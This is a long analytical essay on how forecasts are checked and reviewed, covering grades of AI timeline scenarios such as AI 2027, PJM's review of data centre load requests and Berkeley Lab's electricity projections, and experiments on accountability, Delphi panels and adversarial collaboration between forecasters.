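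In November, the AI 2027 scenario looked too slow. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came with a guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Their result depends on METR's uncertain estimate, though. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, and the lead might disappear. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but worried that some people were overreacting.

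### What outsiders concluded

One outside tracker sorts 53 predictions from AI 2027 into six groups: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its owner reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61% without the predictions that can't be tested yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. AI agents collect the evidence, and the owner approves each change of status. Each prediction has a page that lists the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict, which is more than most graders provide. But the owner checks the statuses against the AI Futures Project's grades where possible, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

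The tracker's main finding is that risks are arriving earlier than the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in spring 2026. The tracker matches this event to Agent-2, a fictional model of early 2027, and calls it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead matches it to a passage about Agent-1, which becomes good at hacking in late 2025. That would make the event a few months late.

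The FutureSearch review, by a contributor to the original timelines forecast, acknowledges that nobody can measure how many details of a story came true or how closely, and then compares passages with the news. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines or fires some "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. The review likens this to the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge later blocked. The parallel is loose because the scenario describes individual employees and the Pentagon's decision targeted a whole company. Searching for parallels also tends to miss the predictions that have none. FutureSearch moved its own date for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

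An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found reality about a month behind the scenario in early October 2025. Losing one month in six is a pace of 83%, which is closer to 65% than a one-month lag suggests. At 65%, reality would have been about three months behind by the end of 2025.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) simplified the grade further, reporting that progress toward AGI had reached roughly two-thirds of the expected pace. The grade covered measures such as compute, revenue and benchmark scores, and the article didn't mention that other averages gave 75% or 84%.

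### Yearly predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids some of these problems by making about ten separate predictions for the next 12 months. Each names an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the authors grade their own predictions with a one-line justification for each, and they never edit the original wording. Since 2018 they have graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

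Graders have the most freedom when they award partial hits, which have become more common. Partial hits made up 8 of the first 59 verdicts but 5 of the 10 in the latest year. The score for that year is 20% if they count as misses, 45% if they get half credit and 70% if they count as hits. One partial hit was a prediction that opposition to data centres would grow in the United States and affect the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the graders withheld full credit because the forecast also required an effect on the results. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* still lists it among the strongest calls.

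The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because they pick unusual events and could score better by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. This is fair, but they give no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 48% is impressive. Many misses were too early rather than wrong in direction. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened, but after the deadline. The record is best on industry (75% with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each, from only four predictions apiece).

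Stated odds make a self-graded list easier to score, but the grader still has to judge the outcomes. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews five tasks that its author had been about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year. One was to write a publishable mathematics or theoretical computer science paper from scratch. By mid-2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some people doubted that the agents could write the papers unaided. The author called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Changing one of five 80% predictions from a hit to a miss raises the Brier score by 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16 if the other four are hits.

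### Scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI race between the United States and China. A one-year audit by an outsider focused on the numbers and found rough support for his claim that compute and algorithmic progress would each add half an order of magnitude a year, although individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend.

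Two later scorecards covered the whole essay but differed on its clearest miss. The first, produced largely by a language model in March 2026, listed revenue as the clearest miss because Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest estimate was $60 billion. A reader objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two with months still to go, and the scorecard's owner softened the wording. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, but whether Aschenbrenner was right depends on whose revenue he meant.

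The other scorecard, from mid-2026, rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade, but they were three to six months behind the best models. The scorecard's owner graded each prediction as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, and published conditions for changing each verdict. The verdict on freely available models would change if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. A commenter thought "clear miss" was too strong a verdict, and the owner conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

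The AI Prophecy Index tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's claims. It marks a claim right or wrong only if the public record is specific enough, and calculates the hit rate from those claims alone. This makes the verdicts easier to defend, but it also lets an author protect their hit rate by making vague claims.

### Benchmarks against company data

A forecast can score well on a measure that matters less than people think. Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that this had happened with forecasts of time horizons. In addition to the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps described earlier between benchmark projections and real work at OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

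If task lengths at work doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. This is the more important claim, and it relies on a few months of data from one company. Researchers may also assign harder work as the models improve, which would hold down success rates even on tasks of the same length.

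Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data in 2025, and notes that AI 2027 expected benchmarks and real work to differ. Its prediction was about METR-style tasks, so the 1.04 grade still holds for that prediction, but Naam's argument weakens the inference from the grade to automated research. He wants AI companies to compete in publishing the information that outsiders need to judge their progress.

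METR and the AI Futures Project don't appear to have answered Naam directly. The commentator Richard Hanania used Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to argue against a critic who had extrapolated from benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's November update drew the opposite conclusion from company data, because METR's work at Anthropic suggested that AI was already greatly speeding up research. Both conclusions could be right, because a company might gain a lot from models that finish huge numbers of short tasks. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

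### Setting the rules beforehand

Authors could remove much of this discretion by publishing a list of gradable claims along with the story. Each claim would need a probability, a deadline, a named measure and a rule for near misses. Authors would also set each claim's weight in advance and keep reporting any prediction they later dropped. Outsiders can do some of this. The Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* turns parts of the scenario into questions and leaves out those that nobody could resolve accurately. It still includes a "mainstream narrative shift", which traders at one point gave a 62% chance.

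Someone other than the author should also do the grading, preferably two people who haven't seen each other's verdicts. How often they disagree would show how much a score such as 57% depends on the grader. But a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned (reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

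AI 2027 predicts that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, which is fairly easy to check. Its prediction for the 80% time horizon still needs to be settled. A central run of the original model gives about three working weeks, while a trajectory that the group built by hand in its newer model gives about a year. The group would have to choose between these figures before seeing the data, and both are well above the range that METR considers reliable.

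## Data centre electricity projections and stakeholder review

Electricity planners review their forecasts more formally than most AI forecasters do, because utilities build power lines and power stations to meet the demand they expect. Forecasts of data centre demand are partly forecasts of AI compute. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expect AI servers to use 55% of American data centres' electricity in 2030. The laboratory has published a series of such reports for the US government. Some electricity forecasts go through stakeholder review, in which people who supply the data or will pay for the power can question the numbers before publication.

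### Building up and extrapolating

A bottom-up model starts from equipment. Analysts use shipments and typical lifetimes to estimate how many servers are running, multiply by each server's average power, and then multiply by a factor for cooling and other overheads. Average power depends on how hard the servers work:

average power = busy power × u + idle power × (1 − u)

Utilisation, u, is the share of its maximum computing work that a server does over the year. For example, a server that draws 7 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle averages 3 kilowatts at 20% utilisation, more than half of it from idle time, and 4 kilowatts at 40%.

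Other forecasters extrapolate from past use, often by assuming that electricity use rises with internet traffic. This makes it easy to forecast decades ahead but hard to allow for new technology. Utilities can also start from the power that developers request, which may be far more than the developers will use. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres would together need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

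### Tracing the sources

*Sources of data center energy estimates*, a 2022 review in *Joule*, examined 258 estimates from 46 publications. Mytton and Ashtine recorded 676 links between these publications and their sources of data on servers, storage, networks, buildings and the market. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, and 38% were reports, some of them self-published. Web links to 11% no longer worked, and another 10% were cited too vaguely to find.

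Twenty of the 46 publications relied on IDC, a company that sells data on server shipments. Fourteen relied on the network equipment maker Cisco, which often redirects links from its old reports to new ones. Some of this dependence is hard to see. A 2018 paper used IDC's data and a 2016 Berkeley Lab report. That report used IDC's data and a 2014 paper, which also used IDC's data. A reader could easily mistake these for three independent estimates.

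Weak assumptions can spread from one projection to the next. A 2013 paper linked energy use to network traffic, Andrae and Edler adapted its scenarios in 2015, and the Shift Project, a French think tank, adopted their method in 2019. Many news outlets cited the Shift Project's report, although other researchers had disputed the link since 2016.

Mytton and Ashtine found that readers often can't reproduce the calculations behind published estimates. The wider literature is probably worse, because they excluded publications without a clear method. They didn't judge which estimates were most accurate.

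### Berkeley Lab's assumptions

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that American data centres would use 325–580 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2028, according to Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The range had no central estimate, and readers couldn't see how much each assumption contributed to it. The 2026 update fixes both problems. It gives these results for 2030:

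| Scenario | Change from the reference case | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | None | 649 |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| More custom chips | 15% more chips of the kind Google and Amazon design for themselves | 664 |
| Shorter lifetimes | AI chips last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 |
| Heavier use | Higher idle power and utilisation for servers that run finished models | 782 |
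| Combined low and high | All assumptions at their lowest or highest | 521–843 |

The largest change comes from the servers that answer users' requests. The 2024 report assumed 40% utilisation for them, but several industry experts told the team that actual utilisation was much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues now assume that utilisation reaches only 20% by 2030. Experts also suggested that idle servers might draw up to 50% of their rated power, whereas a hardware architect at a chip company supported the existing assumption of 20%. In the heavier-use scenario, idle power and utilisation are both set at 30%.

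Consulting the industry exposed a doubtful assumption and changed the estimate. But the researchers still had almost no measurements of utilisation, so they replaced one expert judgement with another. Data centre operators could probably resolve much of this 133 TWh difference by releasing their own figures.

Smith and colleagues also disclose problems with IDC's data. In recent releases, IDC cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecasts, because customers are buying fewer but more powerful chips. IDC also counts all custom AI chips as located in the United States, although Google runs some of its own abroad. Readers would have to buy the data to rerun the model.

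The range of 521–843 TWh has no stated probability, so nobody can check its calibration. It also leaves out technological breakthroughs and shortages of grid power. Converting it into the capacity that utilities must plan for requires another assumption, about how much of their connection capacity data centres use. The reference case of 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW over the year. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity, which gives 148 GW. At 70%, the same electricity would need only 106 GW.

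### Earlier projections and later estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that global data centre electricity demand would reach about 945 TWh in 2030, using near-term server shipments as a key input, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* updates the projection, with demand rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Demand grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, slightly faster than the average of about 15% a year implied by the earlier projection.

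Forecasters project nearly identical totals for 2030 but disagree about where the growth will happen. Smith and colleagues' reference case for the United States is about 50% above the IEA's 2025 projection of roughly 430 TWh, although the two teams use similar methods. Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about chip shipments.

Older forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2016, Berkeley Lab expected American data centres' electricity use to grow by 4% between 2014 and 2020. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* lists later estimates of about 60 TWh for 2014–2016 and 76 TWh for 2018, a rise of roughly a quarter over a shorter period. Another bottom-up study, published in 2020, projected 210 TWh worldwide for 2023, but the IEA later estimated that use had already reached 240–340 TWh in 2022.

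Some extrapolations were much too high. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use* lists estimates of up to 1,200 TWh for 2020. Andrae and Edler's highest scenario for 2030 was 8,253 TWh, nearly nine times the IEA's current projection. The bottom-up studies were much closer, but they couldn't use shipment data to predict growth from equipment that customers hadn't yet ordered. Smith suggests that forecasts three or four years ahead can use chip orders and construction already under way, and that longer-range forecasts are much more speculative.

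These comparisons are weaker than they look because most of the later figures are also model estimates. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the 2024 report's range for that year, mainly because IDC had lowered its count of past chip shipments. Ireland has better evidence because its statistics office collects meter readings, which show data centre use rising from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020.

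### How PJM reviews requests

PJM operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its region has about 40% of American data centres, according to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025). Developers deal with their local utilities, which send PJM the requests to add large loads to its forecast.

PJM asks for these requests each July. Utilities submit them by early September and present them that month to the Load Analysis Subcommittee, where PJM's members discuss the forecast. PJM's staff evaluate the requests, show the subcommittee a preliminary list in November and publish the forecast in January. PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) sets out the evidence that utilities need, which depends on when a project would start using power:

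| Start | Evidence | How much PJM counts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | Binding service agreement or construction commitment | Committed projects only |
| 3 to 8 years | Milestones such as control of the site, financial commitments or equipment orders | The utility's documented probability, or 50% by default |
| After 8 years | An explanation of the expected trend | Extrapolation allowed |

A request must normally total at least 50 megawatts. For the 2026 forecast, PJM assumed that data centres would use 70% of the capacity they requested and take at least three years to reach full demand, unless a utility had data to support other values. For most utilities, PJM excluded uncommitted projects before 2030 and counted half of their demand afterwards.

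If a developer asks for 1,000 MW, PJM reduces this to 700 MW and phases it in over three years. Without a commitment from the developer, the project adds nothing to the forecast before 2030 and at most 350 MW afterwards, based on a default probability of 50%. The rules include no data to support that probability.

Even after these cuts, the uncommitted projects totalled more than PJM considered plausible for the whole country. After reviewing national projections from sources such as Deloitte, McKinsey and BloombergNEF, PJM concluded that data centres in its region might grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. It then scaled down many of the uncommitted requests further.

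A national ceiling helps limit double counting, which happens when a developer proposes one project in three places and all three local forecasts include it. The rules don't describe a direct check for the same project in several utilities' requests. The ceiling also relies on outside forecasts that may share sources, a problem Mytton and Ashtine found in the research literature.

PJM also has to avoid counting growth twice within its own model. *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) explains that PJM removes existing data centres from its historical data, forecasts everything else, and then adds back the total for existing and new data centres. Otherwise the historical trend would already include some of the growth that utilities were asking to add. PJM also rejected a request to add an electric vehicle battery plant in Illinois because the addition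 overlapped with its economic forecast.

PJM treated some utilities differently. It didn't halve uncommitted projects from AEP, which had already cut them to less than half of the requests it was receiving. It counted all of Dominion's forecast for Virginia as committed because the forecast didn't exceed Dominion's total under contract. These exceptions seem reasonable, and PJM listed them by utility in November, so members could question them before the forecast was final.

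Utilities have to document their methods and be ready to discuss them with PJM and other stakeholders. But the implementation rules don't provide for a vote or a formal appeal, and PJM's staff make the final decision.

### Before and after adjustment

Utilities asked PJM to include roughly 60 GW of large loads in its forecast for 2030, and PJM accepted 34 GW, 43% less, according to Modo Energy. The effect on the overall forecast is smaller because most electricity demand comes from other customers. In its January *Load Forecast Report*, PJM (2026) lowered its summer peak forecast by 1.6% for 2026, 2.6% (4.4 GW) for 2028 and 0.8% for 2031.

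Stricter review explains only part of these cuts, because PJM also updated its forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy. Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) attributes a 0.7% fall in the forecast summer peak to large loads and a 0.5% fall to economic changes.

PJM raised its longer-term forecast and now expects the summer peak to reach 222 GW in 2036, about 66 GW more than in 2026. That is growth of 3.6% a year, up from 3.1% in its previous forecast, according to Utility Dive. The review is strictest for the next three years, where PJM requires commitments, and loosest beyond eight years, where utilities can extrapolate, so the part of the forecast that is hardest to check gets the least scrutiny.

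PJM publishes its long-term load forecast with spreadsheets, utilities' documentation and a 2022 outside review of its model. PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) includes the model's equations and charts of committed and uncommitted data centre load for each area. Few AI timelines forecasts have this much documentation.

### New rules for large loads

Federal regulators are also changing how data centres connect to the grid. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to create new transmission services for data centres located beside power stations, according to Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*. One is an interim service, which PJM can interrupt, for data centres waiting for grid upgrades to be completed. The law firm Blank Rome (2026) reports that FERC largely upheld the order in 2026.

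In August, after two stakeholder processes and a board decision, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a further change that would let large new customers connect without bringing new generating capacity. During a shortage, PJM could require cuts in electricity use in their areas. States and local utilities would decide which customers had to reduce their use, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

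The data collected for this scheme could help forecasters. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) lists each load's location, start date, size, growth schedule and backup generation among the items to report. But anyone scoring a forecast would have to allow for the cuts in power use that PJM orders. If a data centre has to use less power at the summer peak, its meter reading will fall below the forecast even if the forecast of demand was right.

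### Financial interests and confidential data

Many participants in the review have money at stake. Utilities submit the requests and can earn returns on the equipment they build to meet the requested demand. According to PJM's implementation rules, the adjustments will "ultimately be used to justify decisions to build". Owners of power stations also benefit from high forecasts, because PJM uses the forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy at auction. Customers pay for unnecessary construction if the forecast is too high, but may face shortages if it is too low.

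Opposing interests can improve a review because someone has a reason to challenge an error in either direction. PJM reduces the risk of inflated requests by letting only committed projects affect the auction. But challengers need to see the evidence, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their sites, sizes and deposits secret. PJM uses customers' financial commitments to judge how certain projects are, but doesn't share them with the public or other utilities. A consumer group can therefore see that several gigawatts count as committed, but not how much money developers would lose by cancelling.

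Confidentiality also limits disclosure after a data centre opens. PJM withholds data centres' actual electricity use in the Baltimore area because it would reveal a single customer's consumption. PJM could still publish more totals without revealing any one customer's data, such as the megawatts backed by small, medium and large deposits, provided that each group included several customers.

### Forecasts against the 2025 peak

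PJM has begun comparing its data centre forecasts with actual use. In Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, PJM explains that it gets frequent questions about how certain these forecasts are and will publish a comparison every May. PJM (2026), in its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report*, gives these figures for the July 2025 peak, which it had forecast earlier that year:

| Area | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error |
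|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 | 11% too low |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 | 2% too high |
| ComEd | 546 | 623 | 12% too low |
| PSEG | 289 | 255 | 13% too high |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | 7% too low |

This is a respectable result, but it covers only a few months, when most of the relevant data centres would already have been running or under construction. Many other areas have no historical data. The actual figures come from the utilities that submitted the requests and may include some customers that aren't data centres. PJM also charts forecasts made since 2023 against actual peaks, which extends the comparison to about two and a half years.

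PJM made the forecast in the table before adopting the stricter rules of July 2025, so none of this tests those rules. The forecast total was already slightly too low, so heavier discounts could make near-term forecasts worse. But one summer is weak evidence for that, and the new rules mainly affect projects that don't exist yet.

To find out whether review improves accuracy, PJM would need to compare both the utilities' original requests and its own forecasts with actual demand. No such comparison appears to have been published. One will be possible for 2030, when PJM's forecast of 34 GW will be closer than the utilities' 60 GW if demand is below 47 GW. But a shortage of power stations could hold demand below that level even if PJM's doubts about the projects were mistaken.

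## Experiments on accountability, shared reasoning and trust

Readers cannot easily tell from a record like PJM's how much review improves a forecast, because there is no unreviewed version of the same forecast to compare. Experimenters can make such comparisons by randomly assigning people to different conditions, such as seeing other forecasters' reasons or only their numbers. Most of these experiments use questions about politics, economics or general knowledge that resolve within a year, so their results apply only indirectly to models that forecast AI ten years ahead.

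### Rewarding explanations or results

Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgement, and outcome accountability, where they answer only for whether it was right. A funder who grades AI forecasts on their documentation uses process accountability, while a tournament that ranks forecasters by Brier score uses outcome accountability.

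In 2014–15, researchers compared the two in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. They recruited 1,850 people and gave them 90 minutes of online training in methods such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Over ten months, participants could answer 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

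The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group's scores depended only on accuracy. The second group received a process score. Half of that score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the participants' written explanations without seeing the probabilities. The third group's scores weighted accuracy and process equally.

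| What the score rewarded | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale described earlier. The accuracy group beat the process group by 0.23 standard deviations. The difference between individual forecasters was smaller and wasn't significant on an alternative measure of error. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early-season questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones.

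The researchers think that people held accountable for results learn from them, while people held accountable for process stick to the guidelines. But the groups got different feedback. The accuracy group saw new scores about three times a month, while the process group learned the outcomes but didn't see its Brier scores until the season ended. Some of the accuracy group's advantage may have come from this extra feedback. All three groups could write explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining a forecast makes it worse.

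In every group, people who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, but rewarding people for following them didn't improve forecasts. Perhaps following such guidelines is partly a sign of skill, since good forecasters do it anyway. Similarly, if well-documented AI forecasts turn out to be more accurate, it may be because careful forecasters write better documentation, and requiring better documentation from everyone else might not help much.

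A separate group of forecasters who weren't accountable for anything did much worse, scoring 0.41. They had joined through press coverage and faced fewer entry requirements, so they may have been weaker forecasters to begin with. They were also untrained, but this probably matters less, because an untrained group that was accountable for accuracy scored 0.27.

The choice of what to reward seems to affect forecasting accuracy about as much as training does. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of forecasting tournaments. The group rewarded for accuracy scored 15% better than the group rewarded for process, although that figure is for averaged forecasts.

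Accountability may help less with AI timelines, because forecasts of AGI are politically charged and very uncertain. In a series of experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on tasks that were politically charged or depended heavily on chance. Sometimes it made performance worse, though certain types of accountability helped in some contexts.

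The last column of the table shows that the process group wrote the most persuasive explanations, even though its own forecasts were the least accurate. Every 1,000 readings of its explanations led to 106 changed forecasts, compared with 82 for the accuracy group. Readers who changed a forecast after reading an explanation improved it 85% of the time, and the average gain was the same whichever group had written the explanation. Some of the improvement may have come from news that readers had seen since their previous forecast. Good explanations can spread what a forecaster knows, but a convincing explanation doesn't mean that its author is unusually accurate.

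### Reasons and numbers in the Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine experts' knowledge without the social pressures of a committee. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The organiser then averages the final answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted 16 comparisons between Delphi and a plain average of answers from people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and tied in two.

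In most laboratory studies, the summary contained only a mean or median. Some researchers found that this feedback made no difference to accuracy, or reduced it, compared with no feedback. Rowe and Wright suspected that the feedback also needed to include reasons. In their experiment, published as *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), people forecast economic and political events over several rounds. Depending on the condition, they saw the panel's averages, other panellists' reasons without averages, or no feedback.

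Accuracy rose in all three conditions, so answering again seems to help a little even without feedback. It rose most among people who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less than people in the other conditions, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. An average shows panellists that they disagree with the majority but gives them no way to tell who is right.

An earlier RAND experiment also suggests that relevant facts improve estimates more than knowing where others stand. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked people 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers. Telling people their own percentile in the group was no better than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles significantly improved accuracy. But the experimenters knew the answers and could choose a helpful fact, whereas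 a panellist explaining a forecast may be wrong.

A more recent experiment, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), found no overall benefit from reading reasons. The 252 participants, recruited online, answered ten yes-or-no questions about near-term events. After each answer, they read 6 to 18 responses with reasons, two-thirds of which disagreed with them. At most, they changed slightly more than one answer in ten, and changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. No participants saw numbers without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons work better than numbers alone.

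The design also made improvement difficult. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right at first, and they then read mostly arguments for the wrong answer. If 70% of first answers were right and equal numbers of people then switched in each direction, those who had been wrong were about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to switch as those who had been right. The reasons may therefore have helped people tell good answers from bad ones, even though the group got no more accurate.

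The Delphi research is hard to apply to expert panels. Many studies used students, and some asked them for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright cite one study in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate outside it. Samples are also small, because each panel counts as one observation. Bolger and colleagues calculate that properly comparing panels of five with panels of nine would take 840 people. They avoided this problem by showing each participant responses that they had collected beforehand.

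Some experiments with real experts don't measure accuracy. Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts reasons with summary statistics and others reasons alone, and recorded how many dropped out, how far they changed their opinions and how much they agreed. More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to change their minds appropriately in a varied group that protects minority opinions. The small group of people who review each other's AI forecasts may not be that varied.

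### When forecasters share sources

*Tell Me Why* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests how forecasters' reasons could improve a combined forecast. Forecasters often rely on some of the same information, and if they give their reasons, whoever combines the forecasts can avoid counting that information twice.

Suppose two people are forecasting whether an AI system will pass a benchmark by December. Both start at even odds and read the same METR report, which triples the odds. Each also has a separate piece of evidence that doubles them. Both arrive at odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. Someone who combines all the evidence correctly would get

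3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%

Averaging the two forecasts gives 86%, which is too low because each person knew something the other didn't. Treating the forecasts as independent gives 6 × 6 = 36 to 1, or 97%, which is too high because it counts the METR report twice. The correct answer is 92%, but no one could calculate it from the two probabilities alone. This is a good argument for listing the sources of AI forecasts, as Costa recommends.

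Tournament data are consistent with this idea but can't confirm it. In one geopolitical tournament with 743 participants and 199 questions, people in teams that discussed their reasons tended to be more accurate. But team members also shared information, so the effect of the reasons is difficult to isolate. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) applied text analysis to written reasons. Such research can identify what accurate forecasters write, but not whether writing it made them more accurate.

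### Arguments between experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them an unusually strong incentive to explain themselves. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about existential risks, especially from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of exchanging arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

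The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more focused adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

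The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Part of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could cause such harm.

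The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and many had probably heard the main arguments before. Participants in other adversarial collaborations have reported more changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated.

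These results suggest that review is better at correcting errors than at settling disagreements about the distant future. Anyone could confirm the bug in the AI 2027 model by running its code, but there is no such test for an estimate of a 20% risk by 2100. Review may therefore correct two forecasters' models without bringing their forecasts closer together.

Even full agreement wouldn't show that a review had worked. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) ask whether Delphi panels become more accurate or merely reach a consensus.

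New evidence may move forecasters more than argument does. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By spring 2026, after four more years of AI progress, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The public's median was 2037. This comparison can't show what changed anyone's mind, because the panel and the tournament participants weren't the same group, and a question about task length differs from one about extinction.

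### What readers believe

Bolger and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which giving reasons made people much more willing to accept advice, and written reasons had a larger effect than reasons given in person. Documentation does something fairly similar for a forecast, although a few sentences of advice are much easier to judge than a model with 33 parameters.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is encouraging for forecasters who worry that publishing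 intervals will reduce readers' trust. But the experiments used existing facts, and people may react differently to a forecast that AGI could arrive in 10 years or in 120.

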